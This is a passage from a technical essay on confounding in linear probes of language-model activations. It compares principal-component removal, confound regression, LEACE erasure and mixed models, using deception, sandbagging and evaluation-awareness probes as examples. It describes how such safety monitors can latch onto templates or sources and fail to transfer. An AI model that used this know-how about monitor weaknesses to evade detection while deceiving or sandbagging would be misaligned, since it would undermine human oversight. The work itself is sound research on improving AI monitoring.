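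A recorded source tag can serve as a covariate because it isn't computed from the activations. The researcher predicts the label from the activations and the tag together, then drops the tag's term when scoring. In the worked example, the resulting probe uses only u, since v is only noise within a source. However, the fit is only guaranteed to separate the source's effect from u's if it doesn't penalize large weights, and probes with thousands of inputs usually need that penalty.

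### Correcting the two-direction example

In the worked example, the concept moves the activation by 1 along u, the source moves it by 3 along v, and source 1 supplies 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. Suppose first that the researcher computes the principal components of the pooled data without centering each class.

The label y and the source s are each 1 for half of the examples, so each has a variance of 0.25. Both are 1 for 45% of the examples, so their covariance is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. Adding the noise, which has variance 1 in every direction, gives

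variance along u = 1 + 1² × 0.25 = 1.25

variance along v = 1 + 3² × 0.25 = 3.25

covariance of the two = 1 × 3 × 0.20 = 0.60

The first component lies in the plane of u and v, at an angle θ from v, where

tan 2θ = 2 × 0.60 / (3.25 − 1.25) = 0.6

So θ is about 15.5°, and the component is 0.27u + 0.96v. It tilts toward u because positives are more common in source 1. Projecting it out therefore removes some of the concept along with the source.

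The only direction left in the plane is 0.96u − 0.27v, so the probe has to use it. An example's score becomes 0.96y − 0.80s, plus noise with standard deviation 1. Within a source, positives score 0.96 higher than negatives on average, which gives an AUROC of Φ(0.96/√2) ≈ 0.75, up from 0.61. But in 81% of all pairs, the positive comes from source 1 and the negative from source 0, and the average difference is only 0.96 − 0.80 = 0.16. The pooled AUROC is 0.81 × 0.546 + 0.18 × 0.752 + 0.01 × 0.894 ≈ 0.59, down from 0.91.

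After the correction, the probe ranks examples from the same source much better, although judging by the pooled score alone, it would seem that the correction had ruined it. However, the probe now wrongly gives examples lower scores for coming from source 1.

Class centering prevents this. Within a class, the variance is 1 along u and 1.81 along v, as calculated earlier. The covariance is zero because only noise varies along u. The first component is therefore exactly v, and projecting it out leaves u.

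| Correction | Direction left for the probe | Pooled | Within-source | Link reversed | Source 1 against source 0, same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | u + 2.4v | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| First component of the pooled data | u − 0.28v | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| First component after class centering | u | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The last column repeats the fourth check from the audit. A value of 0.29 is as much a warning as 0.97 would be, because either way the score depends on the source.

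If source 1 supplies all of the positives and none of the negatives, both versions fail, and neither one's AUROC is evidence about the concept. The first component of the pooled data is then (u + 3v)/√10, the entire difference between the classes, and projecting it out leaves an AUROC of 0.50. This happened when Sahoo and colleagues removed benchmark identity from their probe for reasoning types. With class centering, the source no longer varies, because each class comes from a single source. All directions then have variance 1, so noise determines the first component. Removing it barely changes the probe, which remains u + 3v with an AUROC of 0.99.

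### Components that carry the concept

The correction works in this example partly because the source moves the activation more than the concept does. If the concept moves the activation by 3 and the source by 1, the first component of the pooled data lies about 15° from u instead. Removing it lowers the within-source AUROC from 0.98 to 0.71, so the correction does far more harm than the confounding did.

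This could easily happen with real probes, because researchers often write datasets to make the concept vary. For example, in Burns and colleagues' work on finding truth without labels, the first principal component of the paired differences was almost as accurate as CCS.

Class centering protects the concept in this case too, but only if the concept is equally strong in every example of a class. If some lies are blatant and others half-hearted, the concept varies among the lies and may become a leading component even after centering. This is a reason to check each component's AUROC for the label within each source before removing it.

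In genetics, the standard correction for principal components also removes a little true signal. Sotoudeh and colleagues used families in the UK Biobank to test whether the top 40 genetic components have real effects on nine traits, and found some, most consistently for height and years of education. The effects were small, and correcting for the components made no apparent difference to the within-family estimates for polygenic scores.

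A component can also mix the concept with something unrelated, and removing it then creates a new bias. Grinde, Browning and colleagues (2024), in *Adjusting for principal components can induce collider bias in genome-wide association studies*, found this in genetic data from African Americans. The first component correlated at more than 0.99 with the share of African ancestry. Later components often reflected a few stretches of DNA on different chromosomes.

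They then simulated a trait that depended on a single variant on chromosome 4. With one component as a covariate, the analysis found only that variant. With four, it also found an association on chromosome 6, where no variant had any effect. They call this collider bias. Suppose a component is roughly the sum of two variants, A and B, and only A affects the trait. Among people with the same value of the component, those with more of A must have less of B, so B becomes associated with the trait too. Grinde and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated effect was larger than is typical of real traits, and smaller effects gave fewer false associations. Removing variants that were strongly correlated with their neighbors before computing the components prevented the problem in one dataset, but not in all of them.

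Something similar can happen to a probe. Suppose that the concept moves the activation by 1 along u, and that an unrelated property, such as whether the text contains a number, moves it by 1 along t. If half of the texts in each class contain a number, a difference-of-means probe has no component along t, and its AUROC is 0.76. If one of the principal components is (u + t)/√2, removing it leaves the probe pointing along (u − t)/√2, so it gives lower scores to texts that contain numbers. Its AUROC falls to 0.68. On new data in which every lie contains a number and no honest answer does, its AUROC falls to 0.50, while the uncorrected probe's stays at 0.76.

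### Choosing which components to keep

Daniel Yoo and Adrians Skapars tested the reverse approach on deception probes in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They looked for a few components to keep and discarded the rest. They trained the probes at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using only the role-play scenarios of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and tested them on the sandbagging data and two versions of the insider-trading scenario, which they call Report and Confirm.

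An ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.874 on Confirm, 0.706 on Report and 0.606 on sandbagging. To check whether better principal components existed, Yoo and Skapars started with none and repeatedly added whichever of the top 100 most improved the score on the test scenario. They always fitted the probe's weights on the role-plays. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average, and the resulting probes nearly matched probes trained on the test scenario itself.

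| Components used | Insider trading (Report) | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations, no selection | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with labels from the test scenario | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Top 100, probe trained on the test scenario | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The third row is an upper bound, because a researcher who faces a new kind of deception has no labels for it. But it shows that the role-play data contained enough information for a much better probe, and that the ordinary probe relied on the wrong part of that information.

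Neither variance nor probe weights reliably identified which components to keep. Keeping the same number of components, but choosing those with the highest variance, matched the search only on Confirm, where the ordinary probe already did well, and did much worse on the other two. The components with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred no better than the full activations. Even the components with the largest weights in a probe trained on the test scenario were unreliable, and they scored below chance on sandbagging.

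The method in the second row needs no labels from the test scenario. For each of the 100 components, a language model read the eight role-play examples with the highest scores and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how well it would generalize. The highest rating was 6, which 19 components got in both of two runs. Keeping only those 19 closed 78% of the gap on Report between the ordinary probe and the upper bound, but only 25% of the gap on sandbagging. The experiment covers one model and one training set, so the 78% may not hold elsewhere. Still, reading the extreme examples takes little work, and the descriptions could also help identify components that follow a template or a writing style.

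In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) took their components from separate data. They had Llama 3.2-3B play eight deceptive characters (such as a spin doctor), seven honest ones (such as a whistleblower) and a default assistant, each answering the same ten questions. Averaging each character's activations over the questions largely cancelled the differences between questions and gave 16 vectors. The first principal component of these vectors separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones. They did the same for sycophancy with flatterers and critics.

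They then projected the activations from ten other datasets onto the first three persona components and trained probes on the three resulting numbers. For most pairs of different datasets, these probes transferred better than probes trained on the full activations, but some scores within a single dataset fell. These scores would fall if the projection discarded shortcuts that work in only one dataset, but also if it discarded real information about deception.

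These components could also be confounded. All of the deceptive vectors came from instructions to play a deceptive character, so the leading component may partly reflect the instruction. Similar persona directions from Al Zami and colleagues failed at Llama's middle layer when lies and honest answers had identical wording.

### Regressing out a recorded source

When the source of every example is on record, there is no need to guess which component carries it. Researchers who decode brain scans commonly use confound regression, which predicts each feature from the confounder and keeps the remainder. If X_j is the column of values for feature j and S is a table of the confounders, then

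β̂_j = (SᵀS)⁻¹SᵀX_j

X_j,corrected = X_j − Sβ̂_j

When the confounder is the source tag, the correction subtracts each source's average activation from its examples. In the worked example, those averages are 0.9u + 3v for source 1 and 0.1u for source 0. Subtracting them also removes the part of the concept that correlates with the source, so the probe's score becomes y − 0.8s plus noise. The within-source AUROC is the full 0.76, but the pooled AUROC is only 0.60. The method also needs a source tag for every new text, which a deployed monitor wouldn't have.

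Snoek and colleagues want to remove this overlap so that what remains is clearly not due to the confounder. They decide against a variant that estimates the confounder's effect from one class only, arguing that it does not separate the two kinds of information. In the worked example, however, it does. The source effect estimated from the negatives alone is exactly 3v, and subtracting that from source 1 leaves the concept intact. This works only if the source has the same effect in both classes, which researchers can check if each source contains both labels.

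In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) divide the overlap differently, assigning shared variance to whichever variable contributes most. They tested this on a skin-cancer classifier whose training images contained no microscope-lens marks. As the mark became more strongly correlated with melanoma in the test images, a linear probe's estimate of the mark's importance rose to as much as 12%, while their method's estimate stayed below 1% in the last two layers. The method measures what a network's layers encode and doesn't produce a corrected probe, but it could help researchers decide which recorded properties need correction.

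Confound regression can also fail in ways that are easy to miss. Snoek and colleagues predicted gender from the brain scans of 217 people, with brain size as the confounder. When they regressed brain size out of the whole dataset before splitting it, performance fell significantly below chance in many analyses. In simulated data with no signal, accuracy could fall to 0%.

The cause is similar to that of the problem with balanced splits described earlier. If the confounder follows the label closely, the regression makes the two class averages of every feature nearly equal over the whole dataset. A feature that happens to be higher for women in the training part must then be higher for men in the test part, so the classifier learns the wrong sign. Fitting the regression on the training part alone and applying the same coefficients to the test part removed the problem. More et al. also found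 in *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* that this gave better estimates of performance on new data, but the corrections they tried had mixed results when the new data came from a different dataset.

Confound regression can cause the opposite problem for nonlinear classifiers by adding information about the confounder to the features, as Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) found in *Confound-leakage*. Suppose a feature is always a whole number, and the regression subtracts 2.31 from one group and 2.87 from the other. A decision tree can then use the decimals to identify each example's group, though a linear classifier can hardly do so.

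To show how severe the leakage can be, they used the label itself as the confounder, so a proper correction should have removed all linear information about the label. On data about bank customers, the correction raised the AUROC of a small decision tree from 0.75 to 0.98. When they shuffled every feature before the correction, which destroys any real information, the AUROC was 0.99. Logistic regression got worse after the correction, as it should, so linear probes are fairly safe. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* describes a probable real case, in which predictions improved slightly after correcting for sex, age and education. Anyone who corrects the data for a neural-network probe should repeat the procedure with shuffled activations, where a score above chance would indicate leakage.

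### Erasing the source directly

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method, least-squares concept erasure, that needs source tags only for fitting. It makes the smallest change to the activations, in mean squared distance, that stops every linear classifier from predicting the source better than a constant guess. The paper proves that this happens exactly when all sources have the same average activation, or equivalently when no coordinate has any covariance with the source. The formula is

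r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

where μ is the average activation, W rescales the data to have equal variance in all directions, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Q projects onto the directions that covary with the source after rescaling. With two sources there is only one such direction, so nobody has to choose k.

In the worked example, LEACE has almost the same effect as removing the first pooled component. The activation's covariance with the source is 0.20 along u and 0.75 along v, so the only scores in this plane with no covariance with the source are multiples of u − 0.27v. The probe again has a pooled AUROC of 0.59 and a within-source AUROC of 0.75, and it lowers the scores of source 1. Knowing the source of every example doesn't help, because source 1 contains more positives and its average score can match that of source 0 only if the probe offsets this difference in the concept.

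He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable whenever label and source are associated. If a score averages m₁ for positives and m₀ for negatives in both sources, and positives make up 90% of source 1 and 10% of source 0, then the sources' overall averages differ by 0.8(m₁ − m₀). This difference is zero only if m₁ = m₀, in which case the score no longer separates the labels on average. A useful linear probe can therefore give both sources the same average score within each label or over the whole dataset, but not both.

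For a probe, the relevant comparison is between examples with the same label. He and colleagues adapted LEACE to remove the average differences between sources within each label. In the worked example, that difference is 3v for both labels, so the probe is left with u and scores 0.76 throughout, as with class centering.

They tested both versions on the internal vectors of image models. One task was to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with the diagnosis. After ordinary LEACE, an attacker did worse at predicting the tube than someone who knew only the diagnosis, so the erasure looked successful. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The version that works within labels recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with ordinary LEACE and leaked about as much information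 about the tube.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes SPLICE, another method meant to limit the damage. It removes the unwanted attribute while exactly preserving the covariance between the activations and the label. SPLICE wouldn't help in the worked example because it too has to make the two sources equal on average. This again leaves only multiples of u − 0.27v in the plane, so the ranking of the examples stays the same.

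If the sources are recorded, erasing them within each label is usually better than searching for components, especially when data is limited. The worked example assumed unlimited data. With n examples in d dimensions and equal noise in every direction, the first component contains information about the true direction only if the variance that direction adds exceeds √(d/n). For 2,000 examples in 5,120 dimensions, that threshold is 1.6. The source adds only 0.81 after class centering, so the method would need more than about 7,800 examples to find anything. With the same 2,000 examples, averaging the difference between the tagged sources within each label would give a direction with a cosine of about 0.5 with v. This is still a rough estimate, and removing that direction would leave much of the source effect in place.

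These numbers are only a guide, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. This unequal variance also makes an unguided search harder, since topic or length may vary more than the source does and take up the leading components. Principal components are therefore mainly useful for finding confounders that nobody thought to record.

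## Correcting with mixed models

The other main correction in genetics does not require anyone to choose which components to remove. A mixed model is a regression that combines ordinary coefficients, called fixed effects, with group effects that it treats as random draws from a distribution. The simplest version for a probe gives each source its own baseline:

score = μ + β·label + source effect + error

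The score is the probe's output on one example, the label is 0 or 1, and β is how much higher the probe scores positives than negatives from the same source. The source effects, which statisticians call random intercepts, come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²_source, and the errors have variance σ²_error. The regression estimates how much the source effects vary and pulls each one toward their average, most strongly for sources with few examples.

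### Slopes within and between sources

Suppose the worked example has many sources of two kinds. Half are like source 1, with 90% positives and activations shifted by 3 along v, and half are like source 0, with 10% positives and no shift. The difference-of-means probe is still u + 2.4v, and its score is still y + 7.2s plus noise with variance 6.76.

Within a source, positives score 1 higher than negatives, so the slope is 1. The average score is 0.9 + 7.2 = 8.1 in sources of the first kind and 0.1 in sources of the second. It therefore rises by 8 as the share of positives rises by 0.8, which gives a between-source slope of 10. A regression that ignores the sources weights each slope by its share of the label's variance. Of the total variance of 0.25, 0.16 (64%) lies between sources, so the pooled slope is 0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 10 = 6.76.

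The correct answer is 1, but the mixed model also blends the two slopes. He, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed or Random Effects*, give a formula for the blend, which with groups of equal size simplifies to

β̂ = β_within + ω(β_between − β_within), where ω = τ / (1 + R(1 − τ))

Here τ is the share of the label's variance that lies between sources (0.64), and R = n·σ²_source/σ²_error, where n is the number of examples per source. In the worked example, the source effects have variance 7.2²/4 = 12.96, so R reaches 99 with about 52 examples per source. At that value of R, ω is 0.017 and the mixed model estimates a slope of about 1.16. With R = 3 the estimate is about 3.77, and with R = 0 it equals the pooled slope.

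The mixed model blends the slopes because it assumes that source effects are unrelated to the label. Under that assumption, comparing sources would also give an unbiased estimate of β, and ignoring the comparison would waste data. The assumption is false in confounded data, because the sources with high baselines also have many positives. The resulting bias does not depend on the true β, so if the label had no effect within sources, the mixed model would still estimate β at about 0.16 with R = 99 and 2.77 with R = 3.

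Researchers also have to estimate R, and He, Fang and colleagues note that the usual estimates are biased when the assumption fails. This bias can arise in the worked example because the source averages lie exactly on a line with a slope of 10. A steep label effect could therefore account for all the variation between sources and leave none for the source effects.

Statisticians have disagreed about how much this bias matters. A widely cited simulation by Clark and Linzer found it too small to matter in practice. He, Fang and colleagues point out that the simulation used group effects as variable as the errors, so R grew as fast as the number of examples per group. In their own simulations, with 40 groups of 50, the mixed model had a larger overall error than a purely within-group estimate whenever the correlation between group effects and group averages was above 0.3 or below -0.3. For probes,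 the bias should be small when each source is large and has a strong effect. It is more serious when the groups are small, such as a question and its three rewrites.

The repair is to add each source's share of positives, p, as a covariate:

score = μ + β·label + γ·p + source effect + error

*Causal Inference With Observational Data and Unobserved Confounding Variables* traces this method to Mundlak and explains that the group average stands in for confounders at the group level. In the worked example, the method gives a β of 1 and a γ of 9, which is the difference between the two slopes. *Understanding and misunderstanding group mean centering* notes that this β is identical to the one from a purely within-group regression. The mixed model also estimates γ, which measures how much the probe's score changes with the mix of labels in a source. With source-nested labels, p equals the label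 for every example, so no regression can separate β from γ.

### Similarity instead of source tags

Mixed models can also work without recorded groups. The genetic version is

y = Xβ + g + e, with g drawn from N(0, σ_g²K)

Here y is the trait and X contains the variant under test, the reverse of the earlier regression. The random effect g has one value per person. The relatedness matrix K records how similar each pair of people is, so close relatives get similar values of g. For a probe, y would be the label, X the examples' scores along one candidate direction, and K the similarity between examples. If K is 1 for two examples from the same source and 0 otherwise, g is the random intercept described earlier.

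Without source tags, researchers can compute K from the activations. They scale each of the d coordinates to mean 0 and variance 1 over the n examples, collect the results in an n × d matrix Z, and set K = ZZᵀ/d. Two examples are then similar if they depart from the average in the same coordinates. With V = σ_g²K + σ_e²I as the total covariance, the estimator is

β̂ = (XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀV⁻¹y

The eigenvectors of K are the principal components, with one value per example. Along a component with eigenvalue ℓ, g and e together have variance σ_g²ℓ + σ_e². The estimator weights each component by the inverse of this variance, so components with larger eigenvalues get less weight. Relative to a component with eigenvalue zero, a component with eigenvalue ℓ has weight 1/(1 + σ_g²ℓ/σ_e²). The table compares this weighting with deleting the top two of five components.

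| σ_g²ℓ/σ_e² | Weight in the mixed model | Weight after deleting two components |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 0% |
| 9 | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 25% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 100% |

The same rule applies to the random intercept. The comparison between sources keeps 1% of its weight when R = 99 and 25% when R = 3.

In *Correcting for Population Structure and Kinship Using the Linear Mixed Model*, Hoffman (2013) measures the strength of the correction as the total weight that the components lose, which he calls the effective degrees of freedom. The five components in the table lose 3.23 in total under the mixed model and exactly 2 under deletion. The 3.23 is calculated from the eigenvalues and the estimated ratio σ_g²/σ_e² rather than chosen by hand. That ratio depends on how strongly the components correlate with the trait, so the correction is weak if that correlation is weak.

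Shrinking is a disadvantage when there is one strong confounder. Deletion removes the confounder's component completely, while the mixed model leaves some of it. In the previous example, even 1% of the weight moved a slope from 1 to 1.16.

### Leaving the tested direction out of K

If K includes the direction under test, the random effect can account for some of that direction's association with the label, which lowers the power to detect a real effect. Geneticists call this proximal contamination, and *A Fast and Powerful Empirical Bayes Method for Genome-Wide Association Studies* recommends leaving both the tested variant and its neighbors out of K.

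Gonzales, Seo and colleagues (2018), in *Genome wide association analysis in a mouse advanced intercross line*, demonstrated the problem with albinism in about 1,000 mice. A single known gene on chromosome 7 causes albinism, so variants on the other chromosomes should show no association beyond chance. An ordinary regression found far too many associations there. A mixed model with all chromosomes in K overcorrected, giving p-values that were too large. Leaving the tested chromosome out of K gave p-values that matched those expected by chance.

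When the variances are known, the loss of power can be calculated exactly. If x is the tested direction's column of scores and including it adds c·xxᵀ to V, the estimate of β does not change, but its variance grows by c. For example, if β̂ is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.05, it is four standard errors from zero. With c = 0.01, the standard error becomes √(0.0025 + 0.01) ≈ 0.11, and the estimate is only 1.8 standard errors from zero.

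For a probe, the obvious equivalent is to project the tested direction out of the activations before computing K, but this can also remove most of the confounder that K is supposed to correct for. In the worked example, the correction works if the tested direction is u, because v stays in K. But if the tested direction is the confounded probe u + 2.4v, projecting it out removes 85% of the squared length of the source's effect, leaving little of it in K. Geneticists don't have this problem because ancestry is reflected in every chromosome, so leaving one out hardly weakens the correction.

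It would be safer to compute K from something other than the activations the probe reads. For a lie probe, K could be computed from activations on the system prompt. These encode the template and persona but cannot depend on the answer that follows, because a language model processes text from left to right. They may still predict a lie if the prompt makes one likely, in which case the correction will remove some of the real signal.

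### Yes-or-no labels

The genetic equation assumes a trait such as height, with normally distributed errors. A label such as "lie" takes only two values. Mandt, Wenzel and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse Probit Linear Mixed Model*, handle this by putting the same sum through a threshold:

y = sign(Xw + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, V)

The label is now +1 or −1, X contains all the features, and w is a vector of weights. So this method trains a new classifier, whereas the previous one tests an already chosen direction. There is no closed-form solution for w because computing the probability of the observed labels requires an integral over n correlated errors, which Mandt and colleagues approximate.

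Computing K from the features themselves makes the random effect equivalent to a second weight vector, w′, with small weights on every feature. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights in w makes most of them exactly zero. w′ is meant to absorb the confounder, which affects nearly all genes a little, while w is meant to pick out the few genes that matter for the disease. Only w counts as the result. Because w and w′ act on the same features, only their difference in sparsity distinguishes them, so the method can include the tested features in K.

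Mandt and colleagues tested their method on 40 tuberculosis patients and 103 healthy people, using the activity of 48,803 genes. The AUROC was up to 0.12 higher than for the same sparse classifier without the random effect. The test samples came from the same dataset, so this is not evidence of less confounding. It is more relevant that the selected genes correlated less with the first principal component, which they use as a measure of population structure. The selection was also more stable. Over 100 random subsets of the data, their method picked 294 different genes in total, compared with 1,837 for the ordinary sparse classifier.

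A probe on raw activations does not fit the assumption behind this split, because rotating the activation space can make sparse weights dense. The method is better suited to features designed to be sparse, such as the roughly 16,000 that Tiwari and colleagues extracted from Gemma's activations. But a template may activate only a few of these features, and w would then pick up the confounder.

### When mixed models beat principal components

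Yao and Ochoa (2023), in *Limitations of principal components in quantitative genetic association models for human studies*, compared the two corrections on simulated genotypes and on three real collections of 929 to 2,922 people from around the world. They simulated the traits, so they knew which variants had real effects, and varied the number of components from 0 to 90. In every test without environmental effects, a mixed model with no components did at least as well as principal components. Adding components to the mixed model generally did not help, which makes sense because K already contains them.

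Distant relatives explain most of the difference. Each small family has its own pattern of similarity, so a few components cannot represent thousands of weak family relationships, but K includes the relatedness of every pair. The mixed model still performed better after Yao and Ochoa removed the closer relatives, who made up 5% to 10% of each real dataset.

Probing datasets have families too. If a researcher writes 500 questions and has a language model rewrite each one five times, the dataset has 500 families of six, and separating them all takes 499 components. A mixed model should handle this much better, and it also prevents the researcher from counting the six versions of a question as independent evidence.

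The advantage of mixed models over principal components is less certain for the confounders that have caused the worst failures in probes. Yao and Ochoa also simulated traits in which the direct environmental effects of geography and ethnic group made up half of the variance. With one of their two ways of assigning effect sizes to variants, principal components beat the mixed model on all three real datasets. A template that determines the label is more like such an environmental effect than like family resemblance.

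They also mention earlier studies in which principal components gave better-calibrated results than mixed models for variants whose frequencies differ unusually widely between populations. They consider such variants rare in people and did not see the problem in their own data. But a confounded probe finds exactly the kind of direction that differs unusually widely between sources. Another reason for caution is that they tested only continuous traits. Of the earlier comparisons they list, ten of the twelve with continuous traits favored mixed models, while six of the nine with yes-or-no traits had tied or mixed results.

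When Yao and Ochoa gave the mixed model the true group labels, it identified the real variants much more accurately than either correction did without the labels. The p-values were often less well calibrated, which Yao and Ochoa attribute to treating many groups as fixed effects. Random group effects might have avoided this, but they did not test that. For probes, this suggests using recorded source tags whenever they exist, together with each source's share of positives, and using K for unrecorded similarities.

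### Prompts as a random sample

A random intercept allows a source to raise or lower all of a probe's scores. The gap between positives and negatives can also vary by source, and a random slope allows for this:

score = μ + (β + b_source)·label + source effect + error

Here β is the average gap over all sources, and b_source is a draw with mean 0 and variance σ_b². If β and σ_b are both 1, the gap is negative for about 16% of sources, so the probe is inverted on those sources. A large σ_b can mean that the sources contain several different concepts or that the probe responds to their wording.

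Leaving out the random slope makes a result look far too certain. Suppose a researcher tests a probe on six prompts with 1,000 examples each, half of them positive, and the error variance is 6.76 as before. Without random slopes, the standard error of β is √(4 × 6.76/6000) ≈ 0.07. With random slopes and σ_b = 1, variation in slope across the six prompts alone gives a standard error of 1/√6 ≈ 0.41, which more examples from the same prompts cannot reduce.

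The psychologist Herbert Clark described this mistake in 1973 and called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) explains it with a thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman. An experimenter tests people on randomly chosen nouns and verbs and finds a significantly higher score for nouns. Another experimenter does the same with different words and finds a significantly higher score for verbs. Each result may well hold up with new participants and the same words. But the experimenters wanted to compare nouns and verbs in general, and they analyzed their data as if the few words they tested were the whole language.

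In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated how often such tests find an effect that does not exist. In extreme cases, the two simplest tests had a false-positive rate at least ten times the intended one.

Whether prompts should be treated as random depends on the claim. If a monitor will always run behind one system prompt, that prompt can be fixed because the claim doesn't need to generalize to others. A claim about evaluation awareness in general covers every prompt a researcher might have written, so prompts should be random. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompts and test items as random when it assesses evaluations of language models, but treats the models as fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) also treats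 a specific set of language models as fixed, but allows them to be random in other designs.

### Thirty-six framings and four language models

Noël's study of evaluation awareness shows how much the choice of prompt can matter. It used 36 framings, each pairing one way of announcing an evaluation with one way of suggesting ordinary use, and these gave directions about 68 degrees apart. Two earlier studies, each using a single framing, had disagreed about whether larger language models represent evaluations more clearly. Chaudhary and colleagues found that a probe's score rises with model size, and Manek found the opposite.

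Noël measured all 36 framings on four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The score, also used in the two earlier studies, was the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. For each framing, Noël then correlated this score with the logarithm of model size. The correlations ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative, and the results of both earlier studies fall within that range.

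Changing only the contrasting prompt was enough to reverse the trend. Three of the framings shared an evaluation prompt, which described a trial monitored by an oversight team. The correlation was +0.94 when the contrasting prompt described an agent halfway through a job, −0.02 when it described an ordinary request to a production service, and −0.82 when it described a private chat.

The range alone is weak evidence, because a correlation from four points is very noisy. If the scores were normally distributed and unrelated to size, every correlation between −1 and +1 would be equally likely, and 36 of them would cover nearly the whole range. Noël therefore split the test items into halves and computed the slope of each framing's trend on each half. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776, or an estimated 0.874 for the full set of items. So the trends mostly reflect the framings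 rather than the choice of test items.

Noël then divided the variance in the score into components, one for each part of the design and each combination of parts. Average differences between the language models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance. Averaged over all framings, the four models' scores differed by at most 0.023, while the published scores for the same models differ by up to 0.102.

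### Why more prompts help and more items do not

A large component for prompts alone would do little harm. If one prompt raised every model's score by 0.1, the models would keep their order. The harm comes from the model-by-prompt component, which measures how differently each model responds to each prompt. It is the counterpart of the random slope. Noël's reliability formula divides the variance between models by that variance plus the errors that can change their order:

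reliability = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mp/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn))

Here σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mp the model-by-prompt component, σ²_mi the model-by-item component and σ²_res the residual variance. The study averages over k framings and n blocks of test items. Reliability is 1 when only real differences between models affect the ranking.

The σ²_mp term is not divided by the number of items, n, so adding items measures each model's response to one particular prompt more precisely, but the ranking stays specific to that prompt. With σ²_m scaled to 1, σ²_mp is about 47 in Noël's results, which gives the earlier limit of 1/(1 + 47) ≈ 0.021 with unlimited items. With unlimited framings, only the item term of about 0.85 remains, which gives the other limit of 1/(1 + 0.85) ≈ 0.54.

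So items do matter once there are many framings. A common reliability target of 0.8 allows the error terms to total 0.25. The item term alone exceeds that, so no number of framings would be enough without at least 3.4 times as many items. Noël's more practical estimate of about nine framings assumes that language models really differ as much as the published scores suggest, which is generous because averaging over framings removed most of the published spread.

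Noël acknowledges that four models leave only three degrees of freedom for the variance between them. Even if each model's true average were known exactly and the averages were normally distributed, a 95% interval for that variance would run from about a third to 14 times the estimate. Other analyses of a few models may still be possible. *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs* (Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno, 2025) found significant average differences between languages in hate speech detection with a small sample.

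Noël repeated the study on two more model families, with the results below. The reliability is for one framing and is calculated the same way for all three families, so the value for Qwen2.5 is 0.012 rather than the 0.018 in the main analysis.

| Family | Models | Correlation with size | Variance due to the model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 0.8% | 0.012 |
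| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 13.1% | 0.263 |

The 0.8% figure is therefore specific to one family, but the qualitative result holds in all three. The model-by-prompt component is always larger than the variance between models, and the reliability of a single framing is always well below 0.8. The trend with size was positive for most framings in every family, including 83% of them in OLMo-2, so there may be a weak but real trend that one framing cannot establish. Chaudhary and colleagues' correlation, based on 15 models, fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 when Noël corrected for picking the best layer, but that correction does not address Chaudhary and colleagues' use of one framing.

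Using many framings would make the score more reliable but would not make it a measure of evaluation awareness. The 400 test items were synthetic multiple-choice questions for the evaluation class and real users' requests for the deployment class. Word counts alone predicted the class with an AUROC of 0.993, with words such as "choice" indicating evaluation and "write" indicating deployment. A direction that follows the format of an exam question would therefore score well under every framing. When Noël scrambled the labels used to build a direction, the resulting direction still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

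Noël also tried expressing each score relative to such a meaningless direction. Across seven language models, this raised reliability from 0.123 to 0.484. But two of the four Qwen2.5 models scored below the meaningless direction on average, so the corrected score, though more reliable, partly measured how far a model's direction fell short of a meaningless one.

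## Deciding what a remaining failure means

A lie probe trained on balanced data can pass the earlier checks and still fail on a new dataset. It may be confounded, relying on something that accompanied lying in its training data but is absent or reversed in the new data. Or the model may have no single representation of lying, and may instead represent flattering a user, bluffing in a game and denying a secret separately. Better data should turn a confounded probe into one that transfers, but if the model has several concepts of lying, better data on one kind of lie will not produce a detector for the others.

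### What each explanation predicts

A small model shows which tests can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a researcher has ten datasets of lies and honest answers, with noise of standard deviation 1 as before. Under the first explanation, every lie moves the activation by 2 along a common direction u, and a confounder that accompanies the lies moves it by 8 along a direction specific to each dataset. Under the second explanation, lies move the activation by 8 along a direction specific to each dataset, and the datasets share no lie direction. All these directions are perpendicular. The table shows the AUROCs of difference-of-means probes.

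| Test | One concept, ten companions | Ten separate concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Probe from one dataset, tested on that dataset | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same probe, tested on another dataset | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Same probe, own dataset, companion equal in both classes | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Joint probe from all ten, tested on those ten | 0.99 | 0.96 |
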